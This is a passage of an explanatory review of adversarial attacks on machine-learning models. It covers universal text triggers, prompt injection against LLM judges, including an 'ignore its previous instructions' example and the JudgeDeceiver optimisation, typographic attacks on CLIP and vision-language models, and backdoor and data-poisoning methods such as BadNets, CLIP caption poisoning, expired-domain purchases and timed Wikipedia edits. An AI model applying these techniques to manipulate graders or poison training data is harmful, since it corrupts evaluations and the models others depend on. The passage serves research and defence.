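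The attack's success depended heavily on the target label. On pairs that really were contradictions, the best words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues traced the difference to the training data, in which "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with contradiction. Adding "no", another word strongly associated with contradiction, cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.3% without any search. They suspect that entailment predictions depend on how many words the two sentences share, and a fixed phrase cannot increase that overlap for every pair.

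They also attacked models that answer a question by selecting words from a paragraph. A phrase containing "new york" made one model give exactly that answer to 47% of "where" questions. When they changed only "new york" to "los angeles", the success rate was 49%, so changing the target did not require searching for a new phrase. The original phrase succeeded only 6% to 9% of the time on three other models. When they computed the phrase using two versions of the first model, the success rate rose to 31% on one of those three but changed much less on the other two.

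*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that nonsense phrases like these are easy to spot with simple checks. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) found phrases that read naturally and still worked, so a filter for gibberish isn't enough. However, the models attacked in 2019 were small networks trained on a single task, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a fixed phrase would steer a current language model.

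### Language models as classifiers

Many developers now classify text by giving a general language model an instruction and the text, then using a program to convert its answer into a label, instead of training a separate classifier. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks this set-up by using language models to write altered versions of a text. A version counts as an attack only if it keeps the original meaning and the victim model misclassifies it. The requirement to keep the meaning replaces the pixel budget, but it is less exact because someone has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

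Developers often include a few labelled examples in the prompt to show the model what to do, and an attacker may be able to change those examples. Suppose a shop's classifier takes its examples from past customer reviews. A customer could write a review that later becomes an example and changes the labels the classifier gives to other people's reviews. This resembles poisoning, but the model's weights stay the same and the effect ends when the example leaves the prompt.

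In Schlarmann and Hein's OpenFlamingo experiment, the chosen caption appeared more often when they altered the example pictures as well as the last picture. This is only indirect evidence about text, and it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by changing only the examples.

### Making a model prefer one answer

Companies and researchers also use language models to grade answers or rank them, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The person who wrote an answer then has a reason to manipulate the grade. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) states the problem for a judge f that compares two answers, a and b, to a question x. The attacker adds text δ to the end of b so that

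f(x, a, b ⊕ δ) = "b is better"

where ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The attacker usually controls only b, and can't change the question, the competing answer or the judge's instructions.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver as the first attack to compute the added text by optimisation. JudgeDeceiver minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

loss = L(verdict) + α · L(position) + β · L(fluency)

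The first term is low when the judge is likely to output the verdict the attacker wants. The second makes the attack work wherever the answer appears in the list, since the attacker may not know the order. The third penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, which makes the addition harder to detect. The weights α and β set the balance between these aims, and more natural text may win the comparison less often.

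Attackers can also write the text by hand, for example by telling the judge to ignore its previous instructions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests both approaches, starting from answers already known to be poor. The methods require very different access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed texts, such as a false statement that the task is complete | Knowledge of the task and the form of the verdict |
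| AdvEval, PAIR and TAP | The judge's answers to repeated queries |
| Cheating | The probabilities of the judge's outputs |
| GCG and AutoDAN | Full access to the judge or a surrogate |
| Greedy Attack | Probabilities from another model, used to build one phrase for all answers |

Two of the tests are even simpler. One submits an empty answer, and the other repeats a poor translation 128 times. If a judge gives either a good grade, the attacker doesn't need to optimise anything. An attack found by searching on a surrogate still has to transfer to the real judge.

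### Is following a hidden instruction a misclassification?

An optimised string and a handwritten instruction can produce the same verdict for different reasons. The string works through associations the model learned in training, such as the one between "nobody" and contradiction. The instruction works because developers train language models to follow instructions, and the model may not distinguish the developer's instructions from ones in the text it is grading.

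Both can be seen as misclassifications, because the answer deserves a low grade, the model gives it a high one, and the attacker chose that result in advance. A school whose grading system gives full marks to an empty essay has the same problem in either case. The survey also groups the two together, describing JudgeDeceiver as a form of prompt injection, the usual name for attacks that insert instructions into a model's input.

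The opposing view is that a misclassification requires an error about the content. A judge that follows a hidden instruction may contain an accurate assessment of the answer and still output the wrong grade. The remedies also differ, because training the model to ignore instructions in submitted answers could stop the handwritten attack but leave the learned associations in place.

A successful hidden instruction counts as a targeted attack, because the definition depends only on the output. The two success rates are still worth reporting separately, because a high rate for instructions doesn't measure how well the model can tell good answers from bad ones. Some cases fall in between. "This answer is better" is a claim rather than an order, and JudgeDeceiver's fluency term could push its search towards text that works partly as an instruction.

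### Words written in a picture

CLIP is a simpler case because it compares images with labels and doesn't follow instructions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. The attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or queries. OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Multimodal neurons*, notes that pen and paper are enough.

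The idea came from individual units in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to a thing and to text connected with it. One unit responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", so writing "$$$" over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues tested the attack by adding text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight places. They used a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features and counted an attack as successful only if the target became the top label.

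| Added text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels, but changed them a lot, whereas a perturbation with a budget of 16/255 changes nearly every pixel slightly. The success rates are for unusually effective words, which the researchers found by looking for units that respond to text and by trying every short ImageNet class name. A randomly chosen word would probably do worse.

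Handwriting is easier to use than a pixel perturbation but gives less control. *Pixels still beat text*, a post that tested both on CLIP with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, reports that pixel changes could very easily turn one class into another. A person would also notice the label on the apple, but might not find it suspicious, because labels and notes are common in shops and offices.

### Written words and vision-language models

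*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with real objects. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, the researchers made a version with the words covered and another with the words added digitally.

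Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so almost every error was the attacker's chosen answer, and random guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 image-text encoders such as CLIP, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and the digital words by 36. Tests with digital text may therefore overstate the danger of a real note for these encoders. Larger notes lowered accuracy more, but they are also easier to notice.

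The table shows the accuracy of one encoder and several vision-language models:

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
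| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

On its own, the CLIP encoder chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. The LLaVA models all use this encoder, yet the largest of them chose the word only 15% of the time. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can compensate for a weak encoder. But the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, so size isn't the whole explanation. The encoder's role is also less clear than the table suggests, because in a preliminary test, giving LLaVA an encoder that was less affected by the notes did not make it clearly more robust.

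GPT-4o chose the written word in only about 3% of cases, but M-Attack's pixel perturbations made it describe the chosen target more than 90% of the time. Different scoring rules are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A sticky note leaves the object intact, so the language model may receive enough information to tell the clock from the writing beside it, whereas a pixel perturbation makes the encoder's output for the whole picture resemble its output for the target. The two commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and these results don't show how newer ones would respond.

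An attacker can also use a model to choose the misleading text. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* describes self-generated attacks, in which a vision-language model picks a wrong class that looks similar to the right one, or writes a reason for the wrong answer. SceneTAP uses a language model to plan text that fits naturally into a scene. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even when the text was placed in real surroundings.

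### Which parts of the encoder carry the words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP responsible for the effect. They wrote a wrong class name on each image and trained simple classifiers on each layer of the encoder to identify either the object or the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. At the last layer, the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

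An encoder of this kind has many attention heads, each with its own weights for drawing information from the image patches. Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to the patches with text. A few heads in the second half of the encoder directed markedly more of their attention to those patches than the other heads did. The strongest of these heads in a small CLIP model also attended more to the image patches in general when an image contained text, including incidental text such as watermarks.

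To test whether these heads cause the errors, the researchers changed how much information the heads took from the patches. The more information they took, the more likely the written word was to be the answer. The researchers then blocked selected heads, at most about 10% of the total, from adding anything to the vector that summarises the image. For one large CLIP model, the wrong words had lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 79.8% to 51.9%. Blocking the heads raised it to 72.2%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.2 points. A small part of the encoder therefore accounts for most of the effect.

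Written labels also lowered the accuracy of WhyLesionCLIP, a model that classifies skin lesions, by up to 22 points, and blocking the heads recovered up to 19 points. Here the false label can be a believable diagnosis, such as "benign" for a malignant lesion. A doctor would see the writing, but an automatic system might process images that no one checks.

Blocking the heads protects only the summary vector. LLaVA and similar models also use the vectors for individual patches, which can still carry the written word to the language model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that reducing the influence of such components also helped vision-language models answer questions about attacked images, so the same mechanism seems to matter in those models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*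 (2026) finds the relevant heads without labelled examples and shifts their attention away from the image patches while the model is running. Any such change is a disadvantage when the task requires reading, such as understanding road signs.

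## Why can foundation models be steered this way?

Researchers do not agree on why such small changes can steer a model. Four explanations have the most support: tiny effects add up across a large input, models rely on predictive patterns that people overlook, networks store different concepts in overlapping directions, and separately trained models respond to the same pixels in similar ways. All four could be true at once. Most of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than today's foundation models.

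### Many tiny changes add up

According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x

A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. Suppose every weight is either m or −m, where m is positive. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. Each change raises the score by ε × m, so changing all d values raises it by ε × m × d. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only ε × m × √d.

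A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An aligned change therefore moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far as a typical random change of the same size. With a budget of 16/255 and weights of 0.001, the aligned change adds 9.4 to the score and the random one about 0.024. If the model converts scores to probabilities as CLIP does, adding 9.4 multiplies a label's odds against any other label by about 12,600, while adding 0.024 multiplies them by 1.02. (Real weights vary in size, which lowers the ratio somewhat. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 310.)

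This would explain why a model can correctly classify a grainy photograph but fail on an equally faint pattern that an attacker has computed. It also implies that training on random noise should give little protection, which the paper's experiments on handwritten digits support. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Two networks, each trained with a different kind of random noise, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. A less linear network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, still misclassified 55.4% of the examples, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was just 1.2%.

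The linear explanation also accounts for why different models often make the same mistake. If they all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they should tend to choose the same wrong label. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a less linear model. However, these attacks were untargeted, so the result does not show that an attacker could choose the label the models agreed on.

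The linear explanation fails in several ways on larger models. In an exactly linear model, a perturbation adds the same amount to the score of every image, so one computed for a single photograph should work on many others, but in practice it rarely does. An attack on a linear model would also need only one large step, yet single-step attacks seldom produce a chosen label on photographs, while iterative ones can do so reliably.

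A large number of pixels also doesn't make a model fragile by itself. A larger photograph contains more evidence for the correct label, which can raise that label's score just as the perturbation raises the wrong label's score. The network trained on adversarial examples had as many inputs as the ordinary one but made far fewer errors. The sum explains how a small budget can have a large effect, but not why a model gives weight to the patterns that an attacker exploits.

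### Predictive but fragile patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of these patterns are real evidence about the label. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the right answer, so a faint texture common in photographs of hens is as useful as a beak, even if people never notice the texture.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, let y be +1 for a hen and −1 for a monkey. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

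average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a texture feature averages +0.6 for hens and −0.6 for monkeys, and the attacker can shift it by 1 in either direction. Its usefulness falls from 0.6 to −0.4, so it now points to the wrong class and is called a non-robust feature. If beak shape averages ±0.8 and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its usefulness is still 0.7, so it is a robust feature.

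To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images that appear to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a normal training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Use an ordinary classifier to compute a small perturbation that makes it output "cat".
3. Add the perturbation and store the image with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
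4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier on the result.
5. Test the new classifier on normal images with their correct labels.

The new classifier learned to recognise real cats, which it would not have done if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to fool one network. The table gives accuracy on normal test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet is a part of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

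| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the harder test because the visible content also predicts the training labels. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that relied on visible content would label normal dogs as cats and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the classifier often relied on the faint patterns instead.

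In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. An ordinary classifier trained on these images resisted attacks much better than one trained on the originals. This suggests that some of the weakness comes from the data, not just the training method.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from other researchers. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a perturbation might also slightly change visible features, so the random-target images could leak some ordinary evidence about the label. He found that this leakage could produce a little test accuracy. The leakage cannot explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

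Preetum Nakkiran's reply limits the theory more. He constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new classifier trained on them could not learn to recognise normal images. Some perturbations therefore exploit a quirk of one network and carry no general information about the target. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are enough to make a model vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and argues that the original theory does not account for them.

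A perturbation that exploits a bug in CLIP is useless against GPT or Claude, but one that adds faint evidence of a hen may transfer to any model that has learned to use the same evidence. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the closest match on the surrogates gave the worst results on closed models, since an unrestricted search can exploit bugs as well as shared features.

### Concepts that share directions

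The theory of fragile features concerns the data and doesn't explain how a network comes to confuse a pattern with a hen. One proposed mechanism is superposition. A layer with 512 units represents an image as 512 numbers, and researchers often treat each concept, such as "has feathers", as a direction in that 512-dimensional space. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly. This usually works because an ordinary image contains few concepts at once, so the overlaps cause little interference.

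An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose the direction for "hen" has an overlap of 0.05 with the direction for each of 100 unrelated concepts. Raising each of those concepts by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "hen", although none of the 100 has changed much. The perturbation could look like noise to a person, because it contains traces of many unrelated things and no picture of a hen.

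*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they packed more features into each dimension. It was tentative about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Two 2025 papers examined the link in more detail.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data led the networks to use more superposition, which generally made them easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. However, vulnerability dropped when networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount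 of overlap.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so their evidence there is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders described adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately than the ordinary version, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less superposition. But an adversarially trained network might instead keep less detail about each image, which could also make its activity easier to describe. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The theory predicts this increase, but it does not prove that interference caused the errors.

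Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a simpler artificial task, in which they could calculate the best attack exactly. For a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix W and gives each class a direction c, the best perturbation from class j to class k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(cₖ − cⱼ)

The perturbation therefore changes each input according to how much that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes. PGD found perturbations nearly the same as the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension for each class, it no longer needed superposition, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

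They then tested transfer between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the features in the data were unrelated, each network arranged its directions differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When certain features tended to appear together, the networks arranged their directions to limit interference between those features, so their arrangements were more similar. Transfer rose to 33% when the features were linked in pairs, and to 98% when the links covered all the classes and left almost no room for the arrangements to differ.

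The results on images are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers and measured how well the overlaps between class directions correlated with each perturbation's effects on classes other than the original and the target. When a narrow layer compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 59% of normal images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% but the correlation was only 0.16. A strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer of its available dimensions.

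Superposition was enough to make a network vulnerable in these experiments, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. Neither team tested CLIP or a vision-language model. Such models have to fit a huge number of concepts into a limited space, so superposition probably contributes to their vulnerability, but nobody has measured how much.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

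Transfer requires two models to respond to the same pixels in the same way, but not to represent the image with the same numbers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) use two networks that always give identical answers to show why.

Suppose network A represents a picture as the numbers (3, 1) and uses the first as its "hen" score. Network B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and uses the second, so both give a score of 3. If an attacker changes the pixels so that A's representation becomes (5, 1), B's becomes (1, 5), and both scores rise to 5. If the attacker could instead add (2, 0) directly to the representation inside each network, A's score would rise to 5 but B's would stay at 3.

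In general, let φ(x) be A's internal description and w its weights, so that the score is w · φ(x). For an invertible matrix Q, B uses the description Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. The two models give every input the same score, so any change to the input affects both scores equally. A change r to the internal description raises A's score by w · r and B's by w · (Qr), which are usually different. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest such attack on A changes B's score by about √(2/(πH)) times as much as A's on average, ignoring sign. For 512 dimensions this is 3.5%, and B's score falls half the time.

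Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet18 classifiers with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They took 20 images from one CIFAR-10 class and computed a single perturbation to make the classifiers label them all as one chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to compute them. Perturbations added to an internal layer worked on the original classifiers but hardly ever on new ones. The exception was the earliest layer tested, where they occasionally worked on new classifiers, perhaps because the networks had diverged less there.

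This is good evidence about targeted transfer between nearly identical networks, but it does not show that attacks on pixels always transfer. Computing the perturbation on up to seven classifiers did not help, perhaps because the classifiers were so similar. Mixing different encoders does help considerably against closed models. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

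M-Attack and IAU-FOA change an image's pixels, not the closed model's representations directly. They compare embeddings from a surrogate model only to decide how to change the pixels, and the closed model then receives an ordinary image file. The attack can work even if the closed model's embeddings use entirely different coordinates, provided that the same pixel changes move the image's embedding towards that model's own embedding of a hen. Stevinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their linear networks, in which the feature directions affect the best perturbation only through the angles between them, so rotating all the directions together leaves it unchanged.

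The theory is harder to apply to images in vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues tested attacks meant to bypass safeguards and found that altered text often transferred between models, while changes to internal representations usually transferred only between closely matched models. They argue that an image is more like a change to the language model's internal representation than like ordinary input, because each model's projector converts images in its own way. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations of the same images after the projector.

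Yet attacks such as M-Attack do transfer to closed vision-language models, probably because they change what the image appears to show. Any model that describes pictures needs its encoder and projector to convey that information. A perturbation that forces one model to output exact words can depend much more on that model's projector. This would also fit the result from Li, Li and colleagues, whose frame forced exact words and did not work on other models.

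### Which explanation fits which result

The best-supported explanation for targeted transfer is that different encoders share fragile features. The relabelled images show that a perturbation towards "cat" can contain information about cats that a new network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but the result connects what a network can learn with how vulnerable it is to transfer.

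In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the perturbations that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. They also describe cases where attacks do not transfer, so models trained for the same task do not necessarily share weaknesses. Jia and colleagues rely on such overlap when they use several surrogates to emphasise directions that the encoders share. Superposition may explain why encoders share those directions, but the evidence that it controls transfer comes only from artificial data.

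A universal perturbation needs a shared feature and must also have much the same effect on every picture. The linear explanation helps most with the second requirement, because if a model responds roughly linearly, a faint "hen" pattern can raise the hen score whether the picture shows a monkey or a truck. The effect is only approximately the same across pictures, which may be why a pattern has to be computed on many images before it works reliably on new ones.

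Differences between encoders seem to best explain why attacks transfer better to some model families than to others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a budget of 16/255. One standard method fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, but fooled the transformer ViT only 14.5% of the time. A stronger method narrowed the gap, with rates of 84.6% and 46.3%. UnivIntruder also became less effective when Xu and Tang replaced CLIP with SigLIP. However, model families can also differ in their training data and in how they resize images, so encoder design is not the only possible cause.

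For closed models, these explanations are inferences. Researchers can observe that an altered image of a monkey makes GPT or Claude describe a hen, and that some surrogates work better than others, but they cannot check whether the model's internal representation of the image has moved towards that of a hen, whether its encoder resembles CLIP, or whether superposition is involved. For example, Zhao and colleagues had far more success on Claude 3.7 with surrogates that use larger patches. This suggests that Claude's encoder has more in common with those surrogates, but it does not establish the encoder's design or patch size.

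The lower success rates on recent GPT models are equally hard to interpret. OpenAI may use an encoder that differs more from the public ones, process images in a way that weakens the perturbation, or train its models on altered images. The language model may also be better at handling conflicting evidence. OpenAI could distinguish these possibilities by comparing the model's internal representations of the original, altered and target images, but outside researchers can do this only with open models.

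## How does a backdoor make a model output the attacker's choice?

A backdoor attacker changes the model in advance, so the attack can be simple. If the trigger for "hen" is a small white square, anyone who knows this can make the model label the photograph of the monkey "hen" by pasting the square onto it, without computing a gradient or finding a surrogate model.

### The two conditions

Let f be the model that honest training would have produced, f′ the backdoored model, T a function that adds the trigger to an input, and t the attacker's chosen answer. A backdoor should satisfy two conditions:

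f′(T(x)) = t, for nearly every input x

f′(x) = f(x), for nearly every input x without the trigger

Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. They also compare the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs with that of a model without the backdoor, because similar accuracy keeps the backdoor hidden. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private set of examples is high enough. None of those examples contains the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass.

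Under one definition, a trigger is any property that an input either has or lacks. It can be a sticker, a word or something much less obvious.

### How a pattern becomes a shortcut

Suppose a classifier has to tell hens from monkeys using two features. The feature b is +1 if the animal has a beak and −1 if it doesn't, and s is 1 if there is a white square in the corner and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes

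score = w_b · b + w_s · s

and answers "hen" if the score is positive. The attacker adds two pictures of monkeys with a white square to the training set and labels them "hen".

| Training pictures | b | s | Label | Score with w_b = 2, w_s = 0 | Score with w_b = 2, w_s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hens | +1 | 0 | hen | +2 | +2 |
| 4 monkeys | −1 | 0 | monkey | −2 | −2 |
| 2 monkeys with a square | −1 | 1 | hen | −2 | +3 |

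A classifier that ignores the square gets the last two pictures wrong. Training can reduce this error by giving more weight to the square, which doesn't change the scores of the eight clean pictures because s is 0 in all of them. Giving less weight to beaks could also reduce the error, but it would increase the loss on the clean pictures. Once w_s reaches 5, the classifier labels any monkey with the square a "hen". A real network must also learn to detect the square, which is fairly easy because it looks much the same every time.

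Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. In each case, the network gave the attacker's digit for at least 99.9% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Gu and colleagues then trained a detector of American traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker was present. The stickers showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and they worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. However, the detector with the bomb trigger recognised only 76% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88% for the detector without a backdoor, so a user who checked each class separately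 might have become suspicious. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

### Poisoning the captions that CLIP learns from

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training process, and in one test on digits the poisoned images made up 10% of the training data. Someone who can only post pictures on the internet has much less influence. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) asked how many poisoned examples such a person would need to attack a model like CLIP, which learns from images and captions that nobody has checked.

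They tested two attacks. One makes the model misclassify a particular image, such as a certain photograph of a monkey:

1. Collect captions that contain the target word, such as "a hen in a farmyard".
2. Pair the same photograph with each of these captions.
3. Get the pairs into the training data.

Training then increases the similarity between the embeddings of the photograph and the captions. It could do this by moving the photograph's embedding or the captions' embeddings. Only moving the photograph's embedding helps the attacker, who wants the photograph to match "hen" whatever caption the user writes. The attacker therefore varies the captions, because moving one image's embedding is simpler than moving the embeddings of many different sentences.

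The other attack plants a backdoor. The attacker puts the same small checkerboard patch on many different images, rather than repeating one photograph, and pairs each image with a caption about the target. The images have little in common except the patch, so the model learns to associate the patch with the target.

| | One particular image | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | The same image with different captions | Different images with the same patch |
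| What the attacker does after training | Nothing | Adds the patch to any image |
| Pairs needed among 3 million | 3 (0.0001%) | 300 (0.01%) |
| Success rate | About 40% | About 50% |

Carlini and Terzis counted an attack as successful if the model chose the attacker's label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To measure success, they trained 32 models for each backdoor setting and another 32 for the attack on particular images. None of the models had a statistically significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

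The attack on one image needs very few examples, probably because the model only has to memorise that image, but the attacker must pick the image before training. This attack produces a targeted misclassification without a trigger, so it is poisoning but not a backdoor. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) draws the same distinction. A backdoor takes about a hundred times as many examples but works on images that did not exist when the attacker planted it. Researchers who want a dependable backdoor for testing defences often use more examples. *CleanCLIP* (2023), for example, puts triggers on 1,500 images from the same collection.

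Further experiments varied the patch, the model and the amount of clean data. Training 32 models each time would have taken too much compute, so Carlini and Terzis trained eight and measured how similar the embeddings of two images became when both had the patch. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, and with 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 × 2 patch did not work but a 4 × 4 patch began to. Putting the patch in the same corner every time worked better with fewer than 300 poisoned pairs, but with more, random positions worked much better and the trigger then worked anywhere in the picture.

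Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, worked sometimes with 5 million, and worked every time with 30 million. Adding clean data gave little protection against 300 poisoned pairs, which had about the same effect in a training set of 50,000 pairs as in one of 3 million. However, 75 poisoned pairs had less effect once the set exceeded a million. These results suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

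### Getting poisoned examples into web data

These experiments assume that the attacker's examples reach the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a cheap way to ensure this. Collections such as LAION-400M are lists of image web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was made. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses.

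Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. To see whether people still downloaded such collections, Carlini and colleagues bought domains from ten of them and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they did not serve any images.

An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, because they are part of the published list. To test whether this prevents the attack, the researchers found images whose existing captions mentioned the target class and whose domains were for sale for a total of $1,000. They replaced 1,000 of these images, 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack changed the label of the chosen image to the target in 60% of cases. This figure is imprecise because it comes from one trained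 model and ten target classes. The attack also targeted particular images rather than using a trigger.

Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack on text training data. Many developers train models on the snapshots that Wikipedia regularly publishes of its articles. The snapshot process reaches each article at a predictable time, so an attacker can make a false edit just before then. The snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

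The researchers showed that poisoning was practical, but when they checked two of the image collections, they found no sign that anyone had already bought domains to poison them. After they warned the maintainers of the ten collections, six added a way to check that an image had not changed. Three collections released after the warning still lacked such a check.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

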